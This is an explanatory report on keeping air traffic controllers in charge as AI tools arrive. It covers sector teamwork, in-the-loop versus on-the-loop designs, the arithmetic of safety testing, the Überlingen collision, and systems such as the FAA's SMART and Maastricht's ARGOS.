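# Human-in-the-loop AI in air traffic control: controllers as decision-makers, as judges of AI, and as partners in building it

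## What does an air traffic controller do, and what does it mean to keep one in the loop?

Air traffic control prevents aircraft from colliding and maintains an orderly, quick flow of traffic. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air Traffic Services* (2025), the rulebook for controllers in the UK, lists preventing collisions first among these objectives. Licensed controllers provide the service from the ground, mostly by radio. In most controlled airspace, pilots must get a controller's permission before entering and must then follow controllers' instructions.

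Researchers and air traffic organisations are now developing artificial intelligence (AI) that could choose some of those instructions, mainly to cope with traffic growth. In Stuff (August 2026), Rob Procter, a social scientist who studies controllers at work, cites a prediction that global air travel will more than double by 2050. He adds that NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider, is committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future. "In the loop" can mean that a person approves every instruction, or only that a person watches while software issues them.

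### Sectors and the people who work them

About 16 controllers, one after another, handle a typical flight from Heathrow to New York, according to NATS's *A great relay race in the skies* (2013). Airspace is divided into sectors, which are blocks with limits in area and height that fit together like a three-dimensional jigsaw. Over the Bristol Channel, for example, the controller of Sector 23 passes the aircraft to the controller of a sector named Strumble.

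This example involves area controllers, who handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Tower and approach controllers spend most of their effort putting aircraft in order for the runway. According to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, area controllers spend most of their day finding and solving conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close if nobody acts.

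London's area control airspace has 32 basic sectors. Staff join them into larger groups when traffic is light, so between 5 and 15 groups are usually open at a time (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). Each open group has one tactical controller responsible for it, who talks to the pilots and issues clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as a new heading, level or speed.

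A planning controller often shares the sector with the tactical controller. The planner looks for problems ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* describes the microphone as the tactical controller's main tool and the telephone as the planner's. The two normally have equal authority, unlike a captain and a co-pilot, and each tries to check the other's work for mistakes.

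One person sometimes does both jobs. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, has also developed a set-up in which one planner supports two tactical controllers. Under the FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, American centres use a comparable team, in which the controller at the radar position ensures separation and issues instructions. In the UK, controllers also belong to a watch, a group of about 15 who regularly work the same shifts and come to know each other's habits.

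### One flight through two sectors

SKYbrary's article on the two roles uses an invented flight, IVB995, to show how the work fits together. The aircraft is approaching a sector at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet) and its crew wants to cruise at level 400. It will leave the sector at a point named FIREX.

The planner examines IVB995's flight before it arrives. Another aircraft, ABC123, is already at level 400 and will leave by the same point, so the planner sets IVB995's exit level at 380. A third aircraft, DJK0905, will cross IVB995's path at level 360. The planner therefore advises the tactical controller to let IVB995 climb only to level 340 at first.

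When the pilot calls in, the tactical controller gives that clearance. A few minutes later the controller notices that IVB995 is climbing fast and could pass through level 360 well before the crossing. The two controllers discuss this and agree. The tactical controller asks whether the aircraft can keep up its rate of climb, the pilot confirms, and the controller clears it to level 380. The controller has also noticed that routes diverge beyond FIREX, so a more direct track would bring the flight to its preferred level sooner. That track affects the second sector, so the planner phones for approval and gets it. The tactical controller waits until IVB995 is above DJK0905 before allowing the direct route, then until it is clear of ABC123 before allowing the climb to level 400.

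All this waiting serves to maintain the separation minimum, the least distance allowed between two aircraft. In London's area sectors, aircraft must be either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Above flight level 290, the Civil Aviation Authority allows the 1,000-foot minimum only between aircraft approved for it, and otherwise requires 2,000 feet. The air traffic service provider must justify the horizontal minimum it applies when using radar, and the regulator must approve it. Controllers must also increase the spacing whenever they consider it necessary, and their instructors teach them to aim for ensured separation, which means the aircraft will stay separated even if they receive no further instructions.

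The telephone call to the second sector was a coordination, which is an agreement between sectors on where, at what level and at about what time one will pass an aircraft to the other. Standing rules settle many of these agreements in advance, and controllers negotiate the rest. Between sectors of the same centre, controllers follow local written instructions, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Team Coordination* (2025). At the boundary, the first controller tells the pilot to change to the second sector's radio frequency. Radio contact and control can pass at different moments, and a unit that is talking to an aircraft but does not yet control it may not change the aircraft's clearance without the approval of the unit handing it over. The second sector's team then goes through the same process, taking its own traffic into account.

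IVB995 is one aircraft among many. The controllers scan the whole sector continuously, giving each aircraft a second or two and trying to leave none unattended for more than a minute. They do this for an hour or two until their next break, with radio and telephone calls in between.

### What the tools do, and what they leave to the controller

Controllers used to work out the future paths of aircraft themselves. At Swanwick, the centre that handles London's area traffic, a system called iFACTS took over much of that calculation in 2011. According to Ingenia's *Creating Smarter Skies*, it gives controllers the predicted position, height and heading of every aircraft in their sector for the next 18 minutes. It also warns them when an aircraft deviates from its clearance. According to FlightGlobal, a controller considering a new level for an aircraft can display any conflicts it would cause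 before speaking to the pilot.

Safety nets are automatic systems, separate from these planning tools, for when normal control has failed. On the ground, short-term conflict alert warns controllers of imminent danger. One controller told Procter that colleagues were nervous when it arrived but soon learned that its predictions were right "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and learned in which situations they were wrong. The figure is an impression, not a measurement. Aircraft also carry a collision-avoidance system, which can order the pilot to climb or descend and takes precedence over the controller. Under one civil aviation authority's *Standards & Procedures (ATCIs) Manual* (2013), once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot returns to the clearance.

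Except in that last-resort case, people choose what action to take. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), tools in operation identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". Such a tool could have shown IVB995's controllers the crossing at level 360 and the clash at level 400. They would still have had to choose between a lower level, a turn, a direct route, a change of speed and a faster climb, or some combination of these. The right choice depends on the angle at which the aircraft meet, the wind and the types of aircraft. The UK rulebook also lets controllers use discretion and initiative in unusual circumstances that its procedures may not cover.

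Controllers also do not take the tools' output as given. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They found that controllers learn when a tool needs checking, compare one tool with another when in doubt, and are trained never to rely on tools alone.

### Three ways to build software that chooses

An agent would go a step beyond these tools by observing the traffic and selecting clearances. Much of the British research on agents comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. The project develops its agents in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace and traffic. An agent has many possible clearances to choose from. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) note in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that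 a single aircraft could turn to any of about 70 headings, in steps of five degrees, or move to any of 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. Each additional aircraft multiplies the number of combinations.

One way to build an agent is to write down what controllers do as if-then rules. Hawk, a Project Bluebird prototype, uses rules that its developers took from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials, and arranged in a decision tree. One set keeps aircraft apart, and a second shortens their routes and the time they spend below cruising level. People can read such rules and see why the agent acted. Kent and colleagues see the weak point as the assumption that a standard manoeuvre in a familiar situation will be safe, since solving one conflict may create a worse one further along the route.

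In optimisation, the developers define what counts as a good result, and the software searches for the plan that scores best. Falcon, another Bluebird prototype, represents each flight as a series of points and levels. It repeatedly varies these, moving towards the variations that score better, looking for paths that are safe, efficient and correct at the exit. Controllers also expect tidy headings and standard flows, which are very hard to put into a scoring formula, so an optimiser can meet every stated requirement and still produce a path that looks erratic to them.

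A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data or experience. The type that recurs in this field is reinforcement learning, in which an agent controls simulated traffic, receives a numerical reward for good results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. This takes many thousands of hours of simulated traffic, which is one reason Pepper and colleagues built their digital twin to run at up to 200 times real speed. Kent and colleagues grant that the method copes impressively with larger problems, but the trained agent is usually opaque, so nobody can easily tell why it chose a clearance. It may also issue many small corrections to heading and speed, which would overload pilots on a voice radio channel.

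Designs can mix these methods. Kent's team propose an agent, Mallard, that picks from an expert list of solutions and simulates the result before issuing any instruction. The simulations include varied winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. Machine learning can also be used only for prediction. The London digital twin uses a model fitted to past flights to generate realistic climbs and descents. If such a model gave a controller better forecasts, the controller would still choose every clearance. Researchers use the term "AI agent" loosely, applying it even to Hawk and Falcon, although neither learns from data in the versions Carvell and colleagues describe.

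### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Someone has to decide whether an AI agent's choice takes effect. Procter and Rouncefield describe two likely arrangements. In the first, the controller runs the sector and accepts or rejects the actions an agent recommends. In the second, the agent runs the sector while the controller supervises and intervenes when an action seems wrong.

Suppose an AI agent had been at work when IVB995 called in. With a human in the loop, the agent would have proposed a climb to level 340, and the tactical controller would have checked the proposal against DJK0905 and the other traffic, then accepted it or chosen something else. The proposal would have taken effect only after the controller accepted it. With a human on the loop, the agent would have issued the clearance itself while the controller watched.

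A practical way to tell whether a controller is in the loop or on the loop is to ask what happens if the controller is busy with a telephone call and does nothing. The aircraft stays at level 320 if the controller is in the loop, but climbs if the controller is on the loop. A design that displays a proposal for ten seconds and then sends it unless someone objects therefore puts the controller on the loop, even though the controller sees every proposal first. Inaction is not always safer, though, because two aircraft that are already converging will keep converging if nobody accepts a good proposal.

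With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and no person is in a position to intervene. Neither of the two arrangements is meant to work this way, but a supervisor who has lost track of the traffic comes close to it in practice. European regulators make similar but finer distinctions by sorting AI into numbered levels. Even the in-the-loop arrangement changes the job, since controllers now devise solutions themselves and would then spend part of their time judging the agent's. The closest current equivalent is the planner's advice about level 340, but that comes from a colleague whom the tactical controller can question.

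### Three meanings of "validation"

When a controller accepts or rejects an agent's proposal during live operation, they judge only that proposal, for particular aircraft at a particular moment. They have to decide while the rest of the traffic keeps moving.

Experts can also validate a whole system before anyone uses it. Carvell's team had instructors watch each agent control three 30-minute simulated exercises and grade it much as they would a trainee. No real aircraft depended on their grades, and they had time to write a report. The researchers call this "human-in-the-loop" testing, which can be confusing because the human takes part in the test rather than in live operations. An agent that passed could later work under either of the two arrangements.

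In control rooms, "validation" has a third, older meaning. A sector validation is the qualification that allows a controller to work a particular sector. Learning a sector well enough to manage it without an instructor can take up to a year, and controllers generally hold validations for two sectors, according to NATS. UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their validations.

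Some questions in this report are about single proposals, such as who decides in the systems now in use or on trial, and whether a person who checks an AI catches its errors. Others are about examining whole systems, including what experienced controllers can judge that a numerical score misses, and how developers use that judgement to improve software. Regulators have to deal with both kinds, because they set conditions for the system and for the person who works with it. Trust also connects the two, since controllers who helped to build or examine a system may later have to decide how far to rely on its proposals. One reason for leaving decisions with controllers is the warning that people who only supervise may lose the skills they would need to take over. Procter and Rouncefield point to the 14-hour rule for sector validation when they discuss this warning.

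## Why are controllers kept as the ones who decide?

Controllers' associations, pilots' unions, NATS and the US government have all taken much the same public position, that AI may advise but people decide. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) is the most explicit. Its policy in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) accepts AI only as decision support that "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic control officer). According to a later IFATCA review, the basis of the federation's wider automation policy dates from 1991, so the position is much older than today's AI.

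NATS commits to keeping humans in the loop only for the foreseeable future, but the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, sets no time limit. In CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, he says "hell no" to the idea of AI managing the airspace in place of a controller. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union of more than 79,000 pilots in the United States and Canada, takes a similar position on pilots. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, calls two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature of every airline flight, as Muntean reports in *AI is learning to fly airplanes*.

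This agreement is weak evidence that the position is right, because unions want to protect jobs and politicians want to reassure passengers. The reasons for the position have to be judged on their merits.

### Situations that nobody planned for

One argument for giving a person the final decision is that too many different things can happen in a sector for designers to foresee them all. Software is dependable only in situations that its designers planned for or its training data covered, whereas people can improvise.

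The profession defines competence partly as the ability to improvise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, expects controllers to recognise that an emergency may be developing, verify what kind it is, and devise their own solutions. IFATCA cites ICAO's framework and argues that humans must remain part of the system to complete its design. For the same reason, IFATCA (2025) opposes licences that authorise controllers solely by the equipment they use. It believes such licences undervalue what controllers' skills contribute "in all possible situations".

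The claim about software is less certain. Mykel Kochenderfer, who researches autonomous systems at Stanford University, told Muntean that newer AI-assisted systems are meant to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation. He also thought the industry still had a lot of work to do to harden the technology. Software may therefore become able to handle more than it does now, though nobody has yet shown how much more.

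Someone also has to notice that a situation is unusual. Suppose false satellite signals shift an aircraft's reported position by several miles, but the data look normal and no alarm sounds. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study of flying with fewer pilots, point out that detecting such a fault depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. An AI agent working from the false position could keep choosing clearances that would be sensible if the aircraft were there. A controller might become suspicious if a pilot's report did not match the display, but might equally be misled.

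The argument therefore supports keeping a capable person close to the traffic, but it does not show that the person must approve every routine climb. That conclusion also depends on a claim about attention and skill, namely that people handle unusual cases well only if they have also been handling ordinary ones.

### Taking over when equipment fails

Equipment eventually fails, and aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a repair. Someone must therefore be able to control them without that equipment.

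On 13 November 2026, excessive data traffic overwhelmed older equipment in the FAA's telecommunications network and made it unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle en route flights, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked.

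During the outage, controllers worked with partial equipment, which an AI agent fed by the same network might not have been able to do. No agent was involved, so the outage is not a comparison of people with software. The controllers' task was manageable because the FAA had stopped new departures, so traffic thinned with every landing.

Taking over from a failed AI would be harder with the extra traffic that AI is meant to allow. Suppose a controller can safely manage 15 aircraft in a sector and an AI raises the limit to 25. If the AI fails at a busy moment, the controller has to manage 25 without it. IFATCA's policy is that controllers who are responsible for decisions should always have the capacity to manage their area safely when tools fail, and it calls for a risk assessment that considers traffic complexity and backup systems. A provider that follows this policy strictly has to limit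 traffic to what controllers can handle unaided or with a backup that will still be working. This may rule out much of the hoped-for capacity.

Good separation practice eases the problem. If the agent has ensured separation between every pair of aircraft, the controller has time to rebuild a picture of the traffic. Alex Bristol, chief executive of the Swiss provider Skyguide and a former Heathrow approach controller, writes in the air traffic safety magazine HindSight (2024) that pilots can let automation hold an aircraft steady in stable conditions, but controllers today cannot step back in the same way. He expects automated systems to take a greater role in routine safety as traffic grows, and he thinks designers have to solve the problem of keeping people able to step in.

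### Thirty million hours without a failure

A third argument is that air traffic control has to keep its accident rate extremely low, and testing alone cannot practically show that a new system achieves such a rate. Therefore the system should not decide by itself on the basis of its test results.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−pt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the test has to be so long that a system with a rate of exactly p would have had only a 5% chance of passing it without a failure:

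e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, t is 30 million hours of testing without a failure. A thousand simulators running nonstop complete 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need about 3.4 years. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 47 million hours. If the developers then change the software to remove the fault, they have a different system, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

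Live operation would not supply the hours quickly either. If London's area control has ten sector groups open on average, it accumulates about 88,000 sector-hours a year, so a test of 30 million hours would take more than three centuries.

A thousand copies of Project Bluebird's digital twin, each running at its top speed of 200 times real time, would finish the test in just over six days. But those simulated hours would be evidence only about the traffic, weather, equipment and pilots that the simulator reproduces. Suppose that in one real hour out of 100,000 something happens that the simulator lacks, and that the agent fails in one out of every 100 such hours. That is one failure in 10 million hours, which uses up the whole allowance, and it would never appear in the test however long it ran. The main difficulty is then to show that the simulator is faithful enough, rather than to run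 enough hours, and that requires some way of knowing what it leaves out.

Adding a controller reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous proposal once in 100,000 hours and the controller fails to catch one in 100 of them. If both rates hold when they work together in practice, a dangerous clearance gets through once in 10 million hours. The developers need only 300,000 failure-free hours to support the agent's rate. They could support the controller's rate by presenting controllers with about 300 dangerous proposals, if the controllers caught every one. Both tests are feasible, although the two results together give somewhat less than 95% confidence.

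The controller's figure is the weak point, because an experiment with 300 dangerous proposals is very different from a job in which they come once in 100,000 hours. A controller who worked 1,500 hours a year would wait about 67 years for one, and people's attention lapses when errors are rare. The two rates may also be linked. If wrong wind data lead the agent to make a bad proposal, the same data may make it look reasonable to the controller checking it. And if controllers in real conditions missed half the dangerous proposals, the agent would still need 15 million hours of testing. Keeping a human in the loop therefore reduces how much has to be proved about the AI, but part of the proof then depends on the human's reliability, which is harder to measure.

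Controllers were not put through 30 million hours of tests before they were allowed to decide, but the present arrangement has decades of live operation behind it. That record reflects controllers working with their tools, colleagues, pilots and safety nets, so it does not prove that an individual controller is that reliable. It is still a reason to change the arrangement in small steps, because more of the record applies after a small change than after a large one. The argument is therefore strongest against an abrupt transfer of authority, and it does not justify permanently ruling out a gradual one.

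### Someone who can answer for the decision

When a decision can lead to deaths, somebody must be able to explain it and answer for it. Software cannot do this in any sense that the people affected would accept, so a person must make the decision.

Accountability by itself does not require a controller to accept each proposal. Someone other than the person who issued a clearance could answer for it, such as a manager who approved the system or the company that built it. IFATCA discusses whether liability might move towards technology providers, and worries about gaps if a third-party vendor wrote the algorithm, though how the law divides liability is a separate matter.

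Responsibility can also work against controllers. Suppose an AI recommends a turn, the controller thinks it is wrong and chooses another, and separation is lost. IFATCA assumes that the controller would almost certainly be held responsible, even if nobody had required them to follow the advice. A controller who expects this has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations. They would still formally make the decision, but fear of blame would strongly influence it.

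IFATCA argues that controllers' responsibility should fall in proportion to the level of automation and their ability to intervene, and that they should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. *Artificial intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position of the European and international pilots' bodies, ECA and IFALPA, also links responsibility to control, asking for humans to keep both full control and accountability. This link makes the argument more defensible. If an organisation intends to hold controllers responsible, it must give them the time, information and freedom to refuse.

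### What the public and the profession expect

Air traffic control also depends on passengers being willing to fly, pilots being willing to follow instructions, and controllers being willing to use their tools. If they all expect a person to be in charge, removing that person could damage the service even if the software were good.

Bristol believes that society "is reassured when humans are still a central part of the process", and that automation must be done with controllers and not to them. He bases this on experience and gives no survey figures. Recent events in the United States fit his view. When the FAA announced SMART, a tool that suggests reroutes to the people who manage traffic flows, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs". The head of the company that built SMART replied, in KUNR's *Do AI and air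 traffic control mix?* (2026), that the tool does not control aircraft and that the human operator is "the decider". The American controllers' union told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, for *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026), that it had not helped design or test SMART, and that new technology should complement controllers' judgement and not replace it.

Expectations are a good reason for a provider to introduce AI cautiously, but they are poor evidence about safety. They can be wrong, and they change with experience, as controllers' view of short-term conflict alert did.

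### The case for giving software more authority

One argument against leaving decisions to controllers is that people make mistakes. Duffy himself said so to CBS News, at a time when several incidents, including a fatal collision at New York's LaGuardia Airport, appeared to involve air traffic control errors. Matthew George, whose company Merlin Labs is developing an AI pilot, told Muntean that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents.

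George has a product to sell, but the larger problem with the figure is that it leaves out the accidents people prevented. Suppose people cause 8 accidents, equipment causes 2, and people prevent 50 others by catching faults in time. Human error then accounts for 80% of the accidents, yet removing the people would make matters much worse unless their replacement caught most of the 50. Nobody can tell from the 80% alone whether software would do better. It does show that keeping a human leads to some accidents, which defenders of human authority should count.

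Staffing is a more immediate problem. In *Flexible Air Traffic Controller Deployment with Artificial Intelligence Based Decision Support*, Meier, Finke and colleagues start from a shortage of controllers in Europe and expected growth in traffic. One response is to have each controller work more kinds of airspace, with AI supporting their decisions. Skyguide tried something similar in a simulation where Geneva and Zurich controllers managed each other's airspace with the help of new software. According to Bristol's account in HindSight, some were sure it would fail but had changed their minds by the end. If the idea works in live traffic, it would relieve the shortage while leaving decisions with people.

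Traffic growth may be harder to absorb. For a long time, providers could respond to a busy sector by splitting it and adding a controller. Procter warns in Stuff that doing so for the traffic now forecast could require a major redesign of UK airspace. One reason is that aircraft spend less time in smaller sectors. An aircraft at 480 knots crosses an 80-nautical-mile sector in ten minutes. If the provider cuts the sector in half along the route, each controller has the aircraft for five minutes, and the flight needs an extra coordination and change of radio frequency. Each controller also has less room to turn an aircraft away from a conflict before it reaches someone else's airspace. At some point the work of passing aircraft between sectors cancels the benefit of having fewer aircraft in each.

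Better tools can delay the point at which controllers' workload limits traffic. Bristol, who worked at NATS, says iFACTS let controllers handle more traffic comfortably and safely, and it did so without choosing clearances for them. An agent that proposes good solutions might add further capacity. But if a person has to examine every proposal, the time this takes will eventually limit capacity, and only transferring some decisions to the agent could raise that limit. This capacity limit is the best reason to reconsider human authority, but it does not remove the need to show that the transfer would be safe.

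### When the machine's instruction comes first

Aviation already gives one machine, the collision-avoidance equipment on board aircraft, priority over the controller. The equipment queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with information such as height, and calculates how soon the aircraft will be closest. It first alerts the crew to the traffic and, if the danger continues, issues an order called a resolution advisory. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

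The reason for the priority rule became clear over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Skyguide controller in Zurich was responsible for a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft that were on crossing paths at flight level 360. German accident investigators reported in 2004 that he was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and that maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and degraded the conflict alert.

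He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the equipment, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what the equipment had ordered. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

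The aircraft collided because one crew followed the equipment and the other followed the controller. If both crews had followed the equipment, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried it, the Boeing would probably have stayed at level 360 while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. The investigators found that the international rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction.

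That rule gives authority to the machine because the last half-minute leaves little time for the controller to see the problem, choose a solution and radio it to the pilot, who must then respond. The equipment also has more recent information about the two aircraft and can coordinate both manoeuvres at once. Its authority is brief and limited to one narrow task. IFATCA accepts the arrangement despite its policy on AI, and holds that controllers are not responsible if a resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation.

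When an agent plans a climb ten minutes ahead, however, a person has time to check its proposal, and the plan involves many aircraft and perhaps another sector. Überlingen therefore does not justify giving such an agent authority over controllers. It does count against any design in which a proposal that needs a controller's approval arrives with only seconds left, or in which a pilot could receive competing instructions from an agent and a person with no fixed rule about which to follow.

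### What happens when one of the people goes

Zurich's second controller was resting when the two aircraft converged. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar but planned arrangement for the cockpit. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, probably for two to two and a half hours at a time. A further concept would have a single pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) required the first concept to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, with technology compensating for the absent one, according to its description of the project.

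EASA commissioned the study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. Rutten and colleagues asked what would change in scenarios such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger if only one pilot were awake. They drew on interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic simulators.

The second pilot does more than share the work. Two pilots check each other's actions, and the researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Pilots also notice when a colleague becomes ill. In an older experiment that the report cites, they took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation, and the researchers judged existing sensors less capable. A pilot who has just woken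 may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The pilot left alone may also struggle to stay alert, and 80% of the crews in one experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period.

Not every result favoured two pilots. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. However, the resting pilot in that test was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and the experiment had few participants.

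The researchers concluded only that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to compensate for the missing second pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) adds that the conclusion is based on the current cockpit design, and that EASA wants more research and new technology before going further. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, cites the study in a paper for ICAO but goes further than its findings, claiming that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety.

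The study compared two people with one person and more automation, so it does not show whether an AI could choose clearances as well as a controller. Its closest parallel in a control room is the pairing of planner and tactical controller. Before giving the planner's job to an AI, a provider would need evidence that the AI could coordinate entry and exit levels well, and that it could also detect a tactical controller's slip or notice that the controller was tired or unwell.

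## Which AI systems are in use or on trial, and who decides in each?

Of the systems in this section, only the FAA's SMART is clearly in routine use. It helps managers arrange traffic well before the aircraft reach a busy sector, which is neither the planner's job nor the tactical controller's. ARGOS, a prototype from the control centre at Maastricht in the Netherlands, and DIRC, a German research system, would take on work with aircraft already in a controller's sector. Two more examples come from an airport tower and a cockpit. Officials and developers often say that a human decides, but that person may have days or only seconds to do so, and may not be the controller.

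### Planning flows and keeping aircraft apart

Flow planning matches traffic to capacity. If a sector can take 40 aircraft an hour and forecasts show 50 heading for it between five and six o'clock, a traffic manager can hold some flights on the ground and reroute others so that ten fewer arrive in that hour. The manager has hours to decide, can consult airlines and other centres, and can revise the plan if the forecast changes. A poor plan delays flights or leaves the sector too busy, but a controller still keeps the aircraft apart.

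Tactical control deals with particular aircraft and much shorter times. Two aircraft each flying at 480 knots toward one another close at 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are at the same level and 80 miles apart, they will break the 5-mile minimum in less than five minutes. Before then the controller has to find and issue a solution while handling other flights. A bad clearance can lead directly to a collision if neither the controller nor a pilot notices the mistake and the safety nets fail.

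It is therefore much easier to give a person real control over a flow plan than over a tactical proposal. The person has time to question the forecast, and rejecting the plan usually causes only some delay. Flow planning can still affect safety. If software wrongly forecasts that a sector has room, managers may send it more traffic than its controllers can comfortably handle.

### SMART advises managers, not controllers

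In June 2026, Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, won a 12-year, $875 million contract to supply SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, the contract also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre. Flight planning staff at Alaska Airlines and other carriers already use a similar product from the company.

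The FAA's SMART software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts where demand will exceed capacity and recommends routes and departure times to avoid the problem. *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* (Davis, 2026) describes it as predictive machine learning rather than the generative AI behind chatbots. One intended use is in storms. The FAA now closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather, although storms are irregular and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

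FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities handling the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision". This seems right as a description of formal authority, since a manager can refuse any recommendation. But the software influences which options people consider, and a manager who receives one recommended route may not look for others. The claim also has little bearing on controllers, because the managers who accept a recommendation do not separate the resulting traffic. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office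 of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it, and how the FAA would document such overrides.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington. It reported that by 10 November SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, with 30 hours of flying time saved in total. The figures do not show how many of those reroutes traffic managers would have found without SMART.

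On the day the tool launched, Don Beyer, the Virginia congressman who objected to using his constituents as guinea pigs, called for the FAA to suspend it. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, a conversation with Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, eased some of his worries. He still helped lead the October letter, which more than two dozen lawmakers signed. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation, and that some frontline staff had heard of the launch only days in advance or not at all. They also cited research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when overworked.

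Duffy, the transport secretary, answered on television by calling SMART essentially "dumb AI" and repeating that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). His answer covers who has authority, but not how the FAA tested the forecasts or trained the people who use them. On the same day, most Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. They feared that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". This fear may be misplaced, because hallucination is mainly a problem of generative AI, but a predictive model can also make wrong forecasts with high confidence.

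The lawmakers understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationally, but the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centres on 10 November, 50 days after the launch. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. Officials have said that operational testing, training and assessments came before the expansion, but that statement did not include the test results the lawmakers had asked to see.

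The network failure that stopped departures nationwide came three days later. The FAA and Air Space Intelligence denied that SMART had caused it. Duffy blamed a project to replace old copper wiring, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

### ARGOS would decide for simple flights

EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, runs the Maastricht centre, which handles high-altitude traffic across national borders. The centre's existing tools only detect conflicts. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's new system, ARGOS, will show controllers a set of conflict-free solutions and propose the best ones. Under certain conditions, such as night traffic, it will also carry out solutions by itself.

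The original idea in EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) was a system that could control traffic between one and three in the morning. The centre's planners decided to automate simple traffic completely under restricted conditions and then widen those conditions gradually. They rejected the more obvious course of automating one task after another in all kinds of traffic because they expected it to lead to a stage in which software makes most decisions and controllers merely monitor it.

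Who decides therefore depends on the flight. In complex traffic, ARGOS would only offer support, and the controller would make every decision. In basic traffic, ARGOS would decide and act. EUROCONTROL describes the controller there as "barely in the loop", meaning that they would neither know about every decision nor have to monitor the software. This is between a human on the loop and a human out of the loop, because a controller is present but may not be following the flight.

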